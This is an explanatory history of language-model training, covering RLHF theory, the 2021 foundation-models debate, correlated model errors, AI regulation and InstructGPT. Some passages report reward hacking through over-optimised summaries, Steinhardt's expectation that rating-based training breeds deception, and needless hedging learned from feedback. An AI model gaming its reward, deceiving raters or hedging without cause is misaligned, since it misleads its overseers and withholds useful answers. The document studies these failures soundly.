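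Some of the gain came from length, because raters tended to like longer summaries and the models learned to write summaries as long as the limit allowed. After a correction for length, the preference for a larger model's summaries over the human-written ones fell from 70% to 65%. That model had 6.7 billion parameters. The human-written summaries were also not a demanding standard, since Reddit users had written them for their own posts. Reinforcement learning for the larger model took about 320 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one AI processor running for a day. Because of the cost, the team did not test whether spending the same money on better example summaries would have worked as well. Still, the result was strong enough to make the method attractive for general requests, and in 2022 Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

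### What the objective does to the starting model

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which shows what preference training would do if it worked perfectly. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is a sum over all possible outputs:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}\right]=-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The right-hand side follows from writing *r*(*y*) as β log *e*^(*r*(*y*)/β) and combining the logarithms. The products ρ(*y*)*e*^(*r*(*y*)/β) don't add up to one, so let *Z* be their total and divide each of them by it. This gives a new probability distribution, π\*:

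$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The objective then equals β log *Z* − β KL(π, π\*). Training cannot change *Z*, and KL is never negative, so the objective is highest when KL is zero, which happens only when π equals π\*. The best policy (the reinforcement learning term for how a model chooses outputs) therefore gives each output its starting probability multiplied by *e*^(*r*/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Direct preference optimisation, a later method, uses this relation to train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

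For example, suppose a base model is asked to explain the moon landing to a 6-year-old and has only three possible completions. The starting probabilities and rewards are invented.

| Completion | Starting probability | Reward | After training, β = 0.5 | After training, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another exercise of the same kind | 0.70 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| An explanation for adults | 0.25 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
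| An explanation for a small child | 0.05 | 2 | 0.52 | 0.11 |

With β at 0.5, the multipliers are *e*⁰ = 1, *e*² = 7.39 and *e*⁴ = 54.6. The products are 0.70, 1.85 and 2.73, and dividing each by their total of 5.28 gives the probabilities in the table. The child's explanation goes from least likely to most likely. With β at 2, the multipliers are only 1, 1.65 and 2.72, so the original order remains.

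The best policy doesn't always choose the completion with the highest reward. With β at 0.5, a model that always gave the child's explanation would get a reward of 2 minus a penalty of 1.50, for a total of 0.50. The mixture in the table scores 0.83.

In the ideal solution, preference training only reweights outputs that the starting model could already produce. An output that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero. If two outputs have equal rewards, the ratio between their probabilities doesn't change.

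However, the formula limits training much less than it seems to. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so any text has some chance of appearing, and the multipliers can be enormous. For the Reddit summaries, Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.03 and scaled the rewards to have a standard deviation of 1. In the ideal solution, a reward one standard deviation higher would multiply an output's relative probability by about 300 trillion. For the positive book continuations, they adjusted β until KL reached 10, making the new outputs typically about 22,000 times as probable as before. Spread over 24 tokens, this is a factor of only about 1.5 per token, so small changes at each token can produce texts that the starting model would almost never have written.

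Training also only approximates this solution in practice. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the best possible reward for a small model by drawing many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them. After two million training attempts, the trained model's reward was still well below this estimate, although further training closed most of the gap. The formula treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a change that improves one answer can alter many others.

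The reward in the formula also depends on pretraining, because developers usually build reward models from pretrained language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, report that one developer used the same preference data to train reward models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When the models scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest and the Llama version scored forms of "Freedom" highest.

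If the reward model scores some unusual text too highly, strong optimisation can make that text common. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies with progressively weaker penalties, and beyond a certain point raters liked the summaries less even as the predicted reward kept rising. In one Reddit post, a user asked whether 28 was too old to take up gymnastics. A heavily optimised summary of the post began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". Similar phrases, with the same misspelling, appeared in summaries of unrelated posts.

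## 2021: the case for foundation models and the objections to it

By 2021 researchers were training models like BERT and GPT-3 on images, protein sequences and other data as well as text. That August, more than 100 people at Stanford University published a report that coined the term "foundation models" for these systems. The university also opened a Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). Within weeks, critics objected to both the name and the report's argument, some of them at the center's first workshop.

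### The argument

Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as any model trained on broad data that people can adapt to a wide range of later tasks. Their case concerns what happens when so many people use such models, and it has five premises:

1. A network can transfer what it learns on one task to other tasks. If the first task is to predict missing parts of the data, nobody has to label anything.
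2. Scale makes this transfer powerful. Faster processors, the Transformer design and a much larger supply of data made the scale possible.
3. Large models acquire abilities that no one built into them. This is emergence, or behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed".
4. A model that can do many tasks spreads its cost over many products, so developers come to rely on the same few models. This is homogenization.
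5. An improvement to a shared model helps every system built on it, and a defect passes to all of them.

"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" concludes that AI systems are increasingly built on a few shared models that no one yet understands well enough to trust. It therefore argues that researchers and companies should study the risks and agree on professional norms before the models spread further.

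Emergence and homogenization had both been increasing for decades, on their account:

| Period | What developers no longer specified by hand | What many applications came to share |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning, from the 1990s | How to perform the task | Learning algorithms |
| Deep learning, from about 2010 | Which features of the data to use | Network designs |
| Foundation models, from about 2018 | Some abilities, such as learning from examples in a prompt | The model itself |

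Emergence and homogenization are more worrying together than apart, because emergence makes it hard to know a model's flaws in advance and homogenization puts the same unknown flaws into many products. The example in the last row is a little overstated. Bommasani and colleagues write that no one anticipated GPT-3's ability to learn from its prompt, but OpenAI had expected it after the earlier attempt with GPT-2.

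The evidence for the premises was also uneven in 2021. BERT and GPT-3 were strong evidence for transfer and scale, and the reliance on a few models was easy to observe. There was much less evidence that a model's defects pass to all the systems built on it, and later researchers found this more complicated than it looked.

Homogenization also affects who controls the technology. Tech Brew's *At Stanford's "foundation models" workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* gives a reported cost of $12 million for training GPT-3, far beyond most university budgets. Bommasani and colleagues worried that academics could study released models but not try different ways of building them. They suggested public investment in computing, similar to that for the Hubble Space Telescope.

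### An unfinished model and a disputed name

Bommasani and colleagues rejected "language model" as too narrow, because some of these models work with other data. CLIP, for example, learned from images paired with text. "General-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model" convey that a model serves many tasks, but not that it is unfinished. *Reflections on Foundation Models*, Bommasani and Liang's October 2021 reply to critics, adds that "pretrained model" suggested that everything noteworthy happened after pretraining. The center also considered "pluripotent model" and "inframodel", and eventually held a tournament to choose the name.

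"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" uses the word "foundation" because a foundation is of little use until someone builds on it. A foundation model likewise needs adaptation, which can involve much more than further training. A company might add rules that restrict the output, a filter for abusive text or a database for checking answers. A model that sometimes generates abuse could be tolerable behind a good filter and harmful without one, so no one can fully assess its harms by examining the model alone. This is a sensible point, but it makes responsibility harder to assign, because the company that trains the model may not know what other companies will build on it, and they may know little about how it was trained.

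The word "foundation" also suggests something solid, which annoyed many critics. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech called the name a brilliant "PR stunt" because it presupposes that the models will inevitably be part of any future AI. Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru, a leader of its AI ethics team, in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute told Tech Brew that the new name was an "attempt at erasure" because someone who searched for "foundation model" would not find that history.

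Percy Liang, the center's director, replied that calling something a foundation doesn't make it a good one, and that these were "shaky foundations". Bommasani and Liang accept that a new term could obscure earlier criticism, but they think this one makes the criticism more serious, because a flaw matters more in a model that supports many others. They also point out that they wrote "foundation" and not "foundational", and that they never claimed these models were the foundation of AI. These replies clarify what they meant, but Riedl and Whittaker were worried about what the name would suggest to everyone else, most of whom would never read the 200-page report that defines it.

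### Objections about grounding and reliability

Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, liked the idea of training a large general model and then fine-tuning it, which his group had done for object detection in 2014. He objected to a stronger claim that the name "foundation models" suggested to him, that language models could be a template for all AI research. His *Response on "Foundation Models"* appeals to the embodiment hypothesis from cognitive science, which holds that intelligence develops as an agent senses and acts in a physical environment. A model trained only on text does neither, so he called large language models "castles in the air", though useful ones. He also thought universities should support many approaches, because in forty years he had seen AI researchers over-invest in whatever was currently working.

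Bommasani and Liang agree that grounding matters, but reply that foundation models need not be limited to text. They mention CLIP; MERLOT, which was trained on YouTube videos with transcribed speech; and PIGLeT, which joins a language model to a neural model of how physical objects behave. There are now many more examples, and the encyclopedia article *Foundation model* lists Flamingo for images, MusicGen for music and RT-2 for controlling robots.

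These models address Malik's objection to different degrees. Flamingo and MusicGen learned from recordings, so they add something like sight and hearing but no action. RT-2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, adds action. Its developers wrote a robot's movements as tokens and trained a model that already handled web text and images to produce them. But RT-2 learned from recorded demonstrations rather than through the trial and error that the embodiment hypothesis emphasises.

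RT-2 also learned language before movement, the reverse of the order in which children learn. That counts against a strict version of the hypothesis, in which language has to rest on physical experience, but Malik didn't hold that version. He wrote that AI need not copy a baby's development. His 2021 judgement that language models had proved themselves only in "narrow" settings has aged badly, since a single assistant now writes software, solves mathematics problems and explains medical results. It is hard to say how much of this breadth could come from text alone, because developers now train most leading models on images as well.

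In *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis argue that existing models are too unreliable to serve as a foundation for AI. Programmers can build a word processor because the operating system beneath it stores and retrieves files with almost perfect reliability. Marcus and Davis think a foundation for AI should be just as reliable at absorbing information, reasoning and interpreting what people say. BERT correctly completed "A robin is a" with "bird", but gave the same answer for "A robin is not a". When GPT-3 was tested as a medical adviser, it told a simulated patient that he should kill himself. In their own experiment, Marcus and Davis gave GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who had accidentally put a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story with the person drinking it and dying.

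Marcus and Davis go too far when they conclude from the juice story that GPT-3 had no idea what grape juice or death was. As a base model, GPT-3 was only continuing a story, and a story that dwells on a strange mixture and a character who can't smell it might well end in a poisoning. The output shows that GPT-3 was unsafe to use as an adviser, which was their practical point, but it is weaker evidence of what the model had learned.

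Bommasani and Liang don't defend the models' reliability. They suggest combining them with methods that impose more structure, such as formal logic. A foundation model would quickly propose an answer, which a slower, more deliberate system would use in its reasoning. The two sides therefore agreed on most of the facts about the models of 2021 but disagreed about whether to expect improvement. Marcus and Davis saw no reason beyond "mere hope" to think the models would improve.

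Some of Marcus and Davis's examples are now outdated. They wrote that foundation models were bad at arithmetic and had no natural way to use databases, so the models could not convert 1,256 Indian rupees into Danish kroner. An assistant can now look up the exchange rate and run a short program to do the multiplication. This is partly a success for the structured methods that Marcus and Davis wanted people to keep, since the reliability comes from a calculator and a database. But it still falls well short of their standard, because the model has to use those tools when they are needed and report the result accurately, and it sometimes fails to do so.

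### Objections about generality and people

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and a co-author of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that led to Gebru's dismissal, objected to the generality of foundation models. She told Lynch (2022) that anyone building a system for every situation takes on the impossible task of making it fair in every situation, whereas a developer working with one community can ask what the risks are there and how people will use the system. Bender also feared that the claims for foundation models would "suck the oxygen out of the room" for other research. During the workshop, she asked whether "Don't" was a possible answer to questions about using foundation models.

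Bommasani and Liang respond to the worry about other research by saying that many of the center's own members work on different or even contradictory approaches. They accept much of the criticism of how development treats people. They write that development generally fails to put people at its center, and they want to replace indiscriminate scraping with practices that respect the people whose text and images become training data. Bender similarly argued that developers should get writers' consent by default before using their text.

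Adaptation partly answers the point about generality, because a company can adapt the general model to a specific community and test it there. But if the pretraining text contains little of the community's language, a filter or a few thousand examples may not make up for it. Bender also asked what information a general model's developer should give to those who use it, so that they can decide which tests to run or whether to use the model at all. European lawmakers later took up that question.

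In a response published by Stanford CRFM, Su Lin Blodgett and Michael Madaio criticise the Stanford report's proposal to build teaching tools on foundation models. They argue that the choice of training data can determine the teaching method without anyone discussing it. A model trained on lecture videos would tend to reproduce lecturing, which learning research has found less effective than active practice. The report also proposed that models learn how to give feedback from StackOverflow, a programming forum whose culture often excludes beginners and women.

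Language raises a similar problem. A filter applied to C4, the web text used to train T5, removed a disproportionate number of documents in dialects associated with minorities, including African American English. A writing tutor built on such text might push students towards the dominant variety. Collecting more data about students could make the tools more responsive, but Blodgett and Madaio worry that it would require more surveillance of children. Teachers would have little say in this because the important choices come before a school sees the model.

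Much of their evidence comes from earlier technologies. For example, free online university courses were promoted as giving everyone access, but most people who completed them were already well educated. This is a good reason to be sceptical of similar claims, though it doesn't test teaching with foundation models. Bommasani and Liang's reply has no section on education. They call for wider participation, which is broadly in line with the criticism, but don't explain how a teacher would influence a pretraining run.

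### Emergence as sudden change

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, thought Bommasani and colleagues had identified the right themes but had not taken them far enough. His *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* first narrows the definition of emergence. Almost any machine-learning system, even a small spam filter, learns behaviour that nobody designed, so Steinhardt reserves the term for a qualitative change that results from changing a quantity, as ice melts when the temperature rises. His examples include GPT-3's arithmetic, which appeared over a 30-fold increase in model size.

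If abilities can appear this way, dangerous ones can too. Steinhardt expected risks from hacking and deceptive behaviour. He thought training on human ratings would encourage deception, because a system can sometimes earn a better rating by misleading the rater, much as the robot that only appeared to grasp an object had already done. He estimated that a new ability takes between six months and five years to become common, while large institutions often take years or decades to respond. Homogenization slows the response further, since a model is hard to replace once many products depend on it. He therefore wanted people to prepare for problems a decade ahead.

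Some sudden changes result partly from how researchers score a test. Suppose a five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right half the time, independently of the others, will get the full answer right 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, this rises to 59%. Steady improvement on each digit then looks like a jump in arithmetic ability. Smoother measures could give earlier warning, but Steinhardt's concern remains, because a user or an attacker needs the whole answer. Hacking, at least, is no longer a distant example, and leading developers now test new models for it before release.

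### Do systems built on the same model make the same errors?

The claim that defects pass from a shared model to everything built on it is the easiest part of the 2021 argument to test. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured whether several systems fail the same people more often than their individual error rates would suggest:

$$H=\frac{P(\text{every system fails the same person})}{P(\text{system 1 fails})\times\dots\times P(\text{system }k\text{ fails})}$$

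If three systems each fail 10% of people and their failures are unrelated, all three will fail the same 0.1% of people. If all three actually fail the same 0.5%, *H* is 5. An *H* of 1 means the failures overlap no more than they would by chance.

In one set of experiments, they trained simple classifiers on census and credit data. Classifiers trained on the same records generally shared more failures than those trained on different records from the same source, even though the two groups' error rates were almost identical.

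Sharing a foundation model had a less consistent effect. The team built systems to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, some from CLIP and some from scratch. Those trained from scratch had the most failures in common, the opposite of what the researchers expected. The researchers suggest that these systems picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs because they were trained on nothing else, whereas CLIP's much broader training protected against this. How the foundation model was adapted also mattered. Adding a simple classifier to an unchanged CLIP led to more shared failures than fine-tuning CLIP, and the same was true of the language model RoBERTa. But a method that left 99.92% of RoBERTa's parameters unchanged produced about as many shared failures as full fine-tuning, so the number of shared parameters doesn't explain the result.

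These were small models and simple tasks. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) examined commercial systems and found that they also tended to fail on the same cases. The difficulty of some cases explained only part of the overlap. The researchers suspected that shared foundation models contributed, but couldn't check because the companies disclosed so little about their systems.

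*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared language models on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, it measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both answered incorrectly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected if models guessed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
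| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Closely related models agreed most. Two Llama models, one apparently built from the other's language model, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time, which directly supports the idea that errors pass from one model to another. Across the Hugging Face models, though, sharing a network design raised agreement by only about 8 percentage points, and coming from the same company by about 7. Pairs with neither in common still agreed far more than guessing would predict, and more accurate models agreed more, so most of the overlap did not require a shared model.

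Guessing is a low standard of comparison, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 60% of mistakes and two others attract 20% each, two unrelated test-takers will give the same wrong answer on 44% of the questions they both miss, compared with 33% if all three options were equally tempting. Errors in the answer key would also raise agreement, since accurate models would all give the right answer and be marked wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more generally that whether models agree "too much" depends on which baseline, models and questions the researchers choose.

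The baseline also matters for *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, although three different companies built the models. Each error was the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Two models' errors on a question include the same outcome, so the errors can correlate even when the forecasts don't. If half the outcomes are yes, two sets of random, unrelated forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25 would have errors that correlate at 0.8. The result is therefore weak evidence about the models unless it is compared with such a baseline.

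A stricter comparison agrees in direction with Kim and colleagues' result. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance, with chance calculated separately for each pair of models. It warns that counting providers can overstate the diversity of a multi-model system. Someone who uses one company's model to check another's may get less protection than expected. Overlapping web data, similar post-training and the Transformer design are plausible causes, but no one has cleanly separated their effects.

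If firms screen applicants with language models that share errors, the same people could be rejected everywhere. Kim and colleagues simulated a market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Not all of these rejections were mistakes, since firms that judged applicants perfectly would also reject the same people.

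Data from real employers show a similar pattern. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that screened applicants with algorithms from one company, pymetrics. Applicants played online games, and a classifier for each position recommended or rejected them based on how they played. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all ten, more than expected by chance. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to reduce their risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. By contrast, in an earlier experiment with 83,000 applications to large US firms, the pattern of rejections was very close to what independent decisions would produce.

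The pymetrics classifiers shared a vendor, a method and most of their games, but they were not adapted from a foundation model. The study therefore supports the broader worry about shared components without testing the narrower one about shared models. More rejections for some applicants also do not necessarily mean fewer jobs overall. If the number of vacancies is fixed, firms that all reject one person will hire someone else. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) therefore examines which candidates eventually get jobs, and whether the effects might be fairly benign even in the extreme case where every firm uses the same algorithm. Even if they were, an applicant whom the algorithm wrongly rejected would still be rejected by every firm.

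The 2021 report was right that a model's errors can pass to the models adapted from it, but replacing one shared model with several would not remove the problem. Models from separate companies also share errors, and the way developers adapt a model affects how many it shares with others.

### From a research term to a legal one

European lawmakers soon had to decide who should be responsible for a model that many companies use. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for providers of "foundation models" and defined the term in words close to Stanford's. The final AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead uses "general-purpose AI model", which resembles one of the names Stanford had rejected. The Act defines this as a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many different systems.

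Generality is hard to measure, so the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 offer a rough test. A model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, or images or video from text. A large model that only transcribes speech would not count, because its task is too narrow.

Since 2 August 2025, providers that put such a model on the EU market have had to keep technical documentation and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the documentation or the information for other companies, unless the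 model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission has had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models under the Act since 2 August 2026.

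Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk. A company that modifies a model without systemic risk has duties only for its own changes, such as the new training data. Ordinary fine-tuning uses a small fraction of the original computation, so most companies that adapt a model don't become its provider, although they may have other duties for the product they build. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's courts have final authority to interpret the Act.

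The United States used Stanford's term more directly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, generally with self-supervision, has at least tens of billions of parameters, and applies across a wide range of contexts. The model also had to be good, or easily modified to become good, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, public health or safety. Companies developing such models had to report their training plans and safety-test results to the government. Until officials set a different threshold, this requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

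## 2021 to 2022: why human feedback became the standard way to make an assistant

In 2021, customers of OpenAI's API still had to word each prompt carefully to get useful answers from GPT-3. Researchers were trying three ways to make this unnecessary: putting a long prompt in front of every request, training the model on existing datasets rewritten as instructions, and training it on answers and judgements from people. All three helped, but human feedback became the standard, especially after ChatGPT. The researchers who developed it had not tested whether it was the best use of the money.

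### A prompt of fourteen conversations

The approach that needs the fewest resources leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) at Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded that year, wanted an assistant that was "helpful, honest, and harmless". In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, they placed 14 invented conversations, about 4,600 words in total, before the user's message. The assistant in these conversations was always polite, helpful and accurate. Two of the researchers wrote the conversations before the team had any tests to tune them for.

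The team then wrote about 200 comparisons, each with a request, a better response and a worse one, and checked which response models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters favoured. The prompt improved the models' choices, and larger models improved more. Larger models also did better on harmful requests, although the assistant in the 14 conversations never refuses anything. Askell and colleagues attribute this to the "personality" that the prompt conveys, which larger models are better at picking up.

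The prompt's effect also depended on model size in other tests. Larger models produced more toxic text than smaller ones without the prompt, but less with it. In programming tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the two largest.

A prompt this long takes up more than half of the 8,192 tokens that these models could handle at once. The team therefore trained a model to behave as if the prompt were always there, a method they call context distillation. If *C* is the prompt, *X* is ordinary text, *p*₀ is the original model and *p* is the model in training, the loss is:

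$$L=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(X\mid C),\;p(X)\big)$$

Context distillation trains a model to make the predictions it would make after reading a prompt, which differs from fine-tuning it on the prompt itself. Suppose the prompt is a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has just read the list gives a high probability to 64. A model fine-tuned on the list learns that such lists are common, but it doesn't learn to begin a new text with 64. Context distillation worked nearly as well as the prompt, which raters preferred only about 53% of the time.

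Askell and colleagues still expected prompting to reach a limit. A prompt may only get a model to imitate a blend of its training data, in which case the model won't do better than the best examples there. For example, imitating an honest travel agent could make an assistant dishonest, because it might offer to book a flight when it has no way to book one. They also doubted that prompts would work as well on future models that had been through several other kinds of training.

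### Instruction tuning on existing datasets

Researchers in natural language processing already had many labelled datasets. T5 had turned every task into text, marking each task with a fixed label. Instruction tuning replaces that label with a request a person might write. For the pigeon example, the model might read "I hate pigeons", followed by a question about whether the speaker feels animosity towards them, and learn to answer "yes". Google's FLAN and T0, from the research collaboration BigScience, both used this method in 2021.

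Researchers wanted models to learn to follow instructions in general, so they tested them on kinds of task left out of training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that such studies consistently found improvements on unseen tasks, with and without examples in the prompt.

However, the datasets were a poor match for what people wanted from an assistant. Researchers had built them around tasks a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Such tasks made up only about 18% of requests from OpenAI's customers. About 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, such as a story about a bear who makes friends with a seal.

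### The three steps of InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to train on real customer requests, but customers rarely sent plain instructions to GPT-3, which often failed to follow them. About 40 contractors therefore wrote the first instructions and answers to them. OpenAI trained an early model on these and made it available for trial in the API in early 2021. The people who tried it supplied most of the later prompts.

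The final method had three steps, each with its own prompts:

| Step | Training prompts | From contractors | From customers | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Most of the example responses for the first step were short, averaging 38 tokens for the contractors' own prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. The model was trained on the examples for 16 passes. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting example responses it hadn't seen, but raters liked its outputs better with more passes. Prediction loss was therefore no longer a good guide to usefulness after the first pass, even when measured on responses written as examples of useful answers.

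In the second step, contractors ranked four to nine of the model's responses to the same prompt. Ranking gives many comparisons for little extra work, because an ordering of four responses contains six pairs and an ordering of nine contains 36. The 33,207 prompts could therefore yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus any ties. Pairs from one ranking share responses, so when the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model trained on each response up to eight times and overfitted. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt at once. InstructGPT models of every size used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, partly because training one with 175 billion was unstable.

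The third step needed no further human work. The model wrote about 256,000 responses to the customers' prompts, and the reward model scored each one. The training algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), limited how far each update could change the model. The researchers also used a KL penalty, as in the summarisation research.

### What raters preferred

The main test used prompts from customers who had supplied no training data. In 85% of comparisons, contractors preferred the response from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the one from GPT-3. Some of this advantage came from testing GPT-3 without a helpful prompt. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best few-shot prompt. GPT-3 did better with the winning prompt, but contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time.

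The contractors even preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is the paper's best-known result, but the small model was still weaker in general ability. It scored 55% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, while GPT-3 scored 78%. The contractors were judging whether a response did what the customer had asked, and a weak model that attempts the task can easily beat a strong one that continues the list of instructions.

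To compare the methods, Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 datasets. They measured how often contractors preferred each model's output to that of a GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the example responses. Contractors preferred InstructGPT in 73% of comparisons, the FLAN version in 30% and the T0 version in 27%. Fine-tuning on roughly 13,000 example responses had therefore worked better than fine-tuning on the nearly 900,000 converted examples used for each of the FLAN and T0 versions.

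The test favoured InstructGPT, since its prompts and raters came from the same sources as its training data. But the results were similar for prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, and when the raters were contractors who had not produced any training data. InstructGPT also followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although its training data contained very little of either. Given a French prompt for a story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, InstructGPT wrote the story, while GPT-3 produced more story assignments, much as it had with the moon landing.

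The gains in accuracy and safety were more mixed. On tasks such as summarisation, where the output should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT invented material 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, according to the paper's introduction. The results section describes the improvement as "small but significant" when people did the judging, and the acknowledgements note that the automatic scores were too generous. When the prompt asked for respectful language, InstructGPT produced toxic output about 25% less often than GPT-3. Without that instruction it was no better, and when asked for offensive language it was more toxic. There was no real improvement on two tests of social bias.

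Some of InstructGPT's faults came from the feedback. When asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin, it said that no one can predict this accurately. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain matters, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, probably because few training prompts contained false assumptions.

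### The alignment tax

Training on customers' requests made the model worse at some other tasks. Researchers call this loss an alignment tax, and it worried Ouyang and colleagues because it may lead developers to prefer a model without this training. The table shows their scores for models with 175 billion parameters and no examples in the prompt. "Mixed" means training also included text of the kind used in pretraining.

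| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | RLHF | RLHF, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0: answers from a passage (F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP: passage questions that need counting or arithmetic (F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU, overlap with a reference translation) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

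The mixed version adds a term to the objective for reinforcement learning:

$$J_{\text{mixed}}=J_{\text{RLHF}}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\log\pi(x)\right]$$

*J*<sub>RLHF</sub> is the average reward minus the KL penalty, *D* is the pretraining data, and π(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a piece *x* of that data. The new term is the pretraining loss with its sign reversed, so the model keeps training to predict ordinary text while it learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight pieces of pretraining text for every response the reward model scored.

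This recovered most of the loss on SQuAD and translation and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's, and raters liked the outputs about as much as before. It did little for DROP, but most of the decline there had also appeared in the model with only supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning wasn't the main cause. With a few examples in the prompt, the mixed model scored 33.3 on DROP and GPT-3 scored 35.3. Because examples show the expected form of the answer, much of the decline may have come from giving answers in the wrong form rather than from a weaker ability to work them out.

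For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, even a KL penalty 100 times the usual strength did not restore the scores, and it greatly reduced the reward. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to responses to customers' prompts, whereas pretraining text covers many other kinds of writing.

### Helpfulness and harmlessness

InstructGPT usually did what it was told, even if the request was harmful, because contractors had put helpfulness first when they produced the training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) tried to train a model to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers chatted with a model that offered two responses at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the better response. In others they tried to provoke bad behaviour, for instance by asking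 for help with a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful response. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A reward model trained on only one of them did much worse than chance at picking the better response by the other. For example, a detailed plan for a robbery is both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal. Training on both kinds of data worked, and large reward models handled the mixture better. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion.

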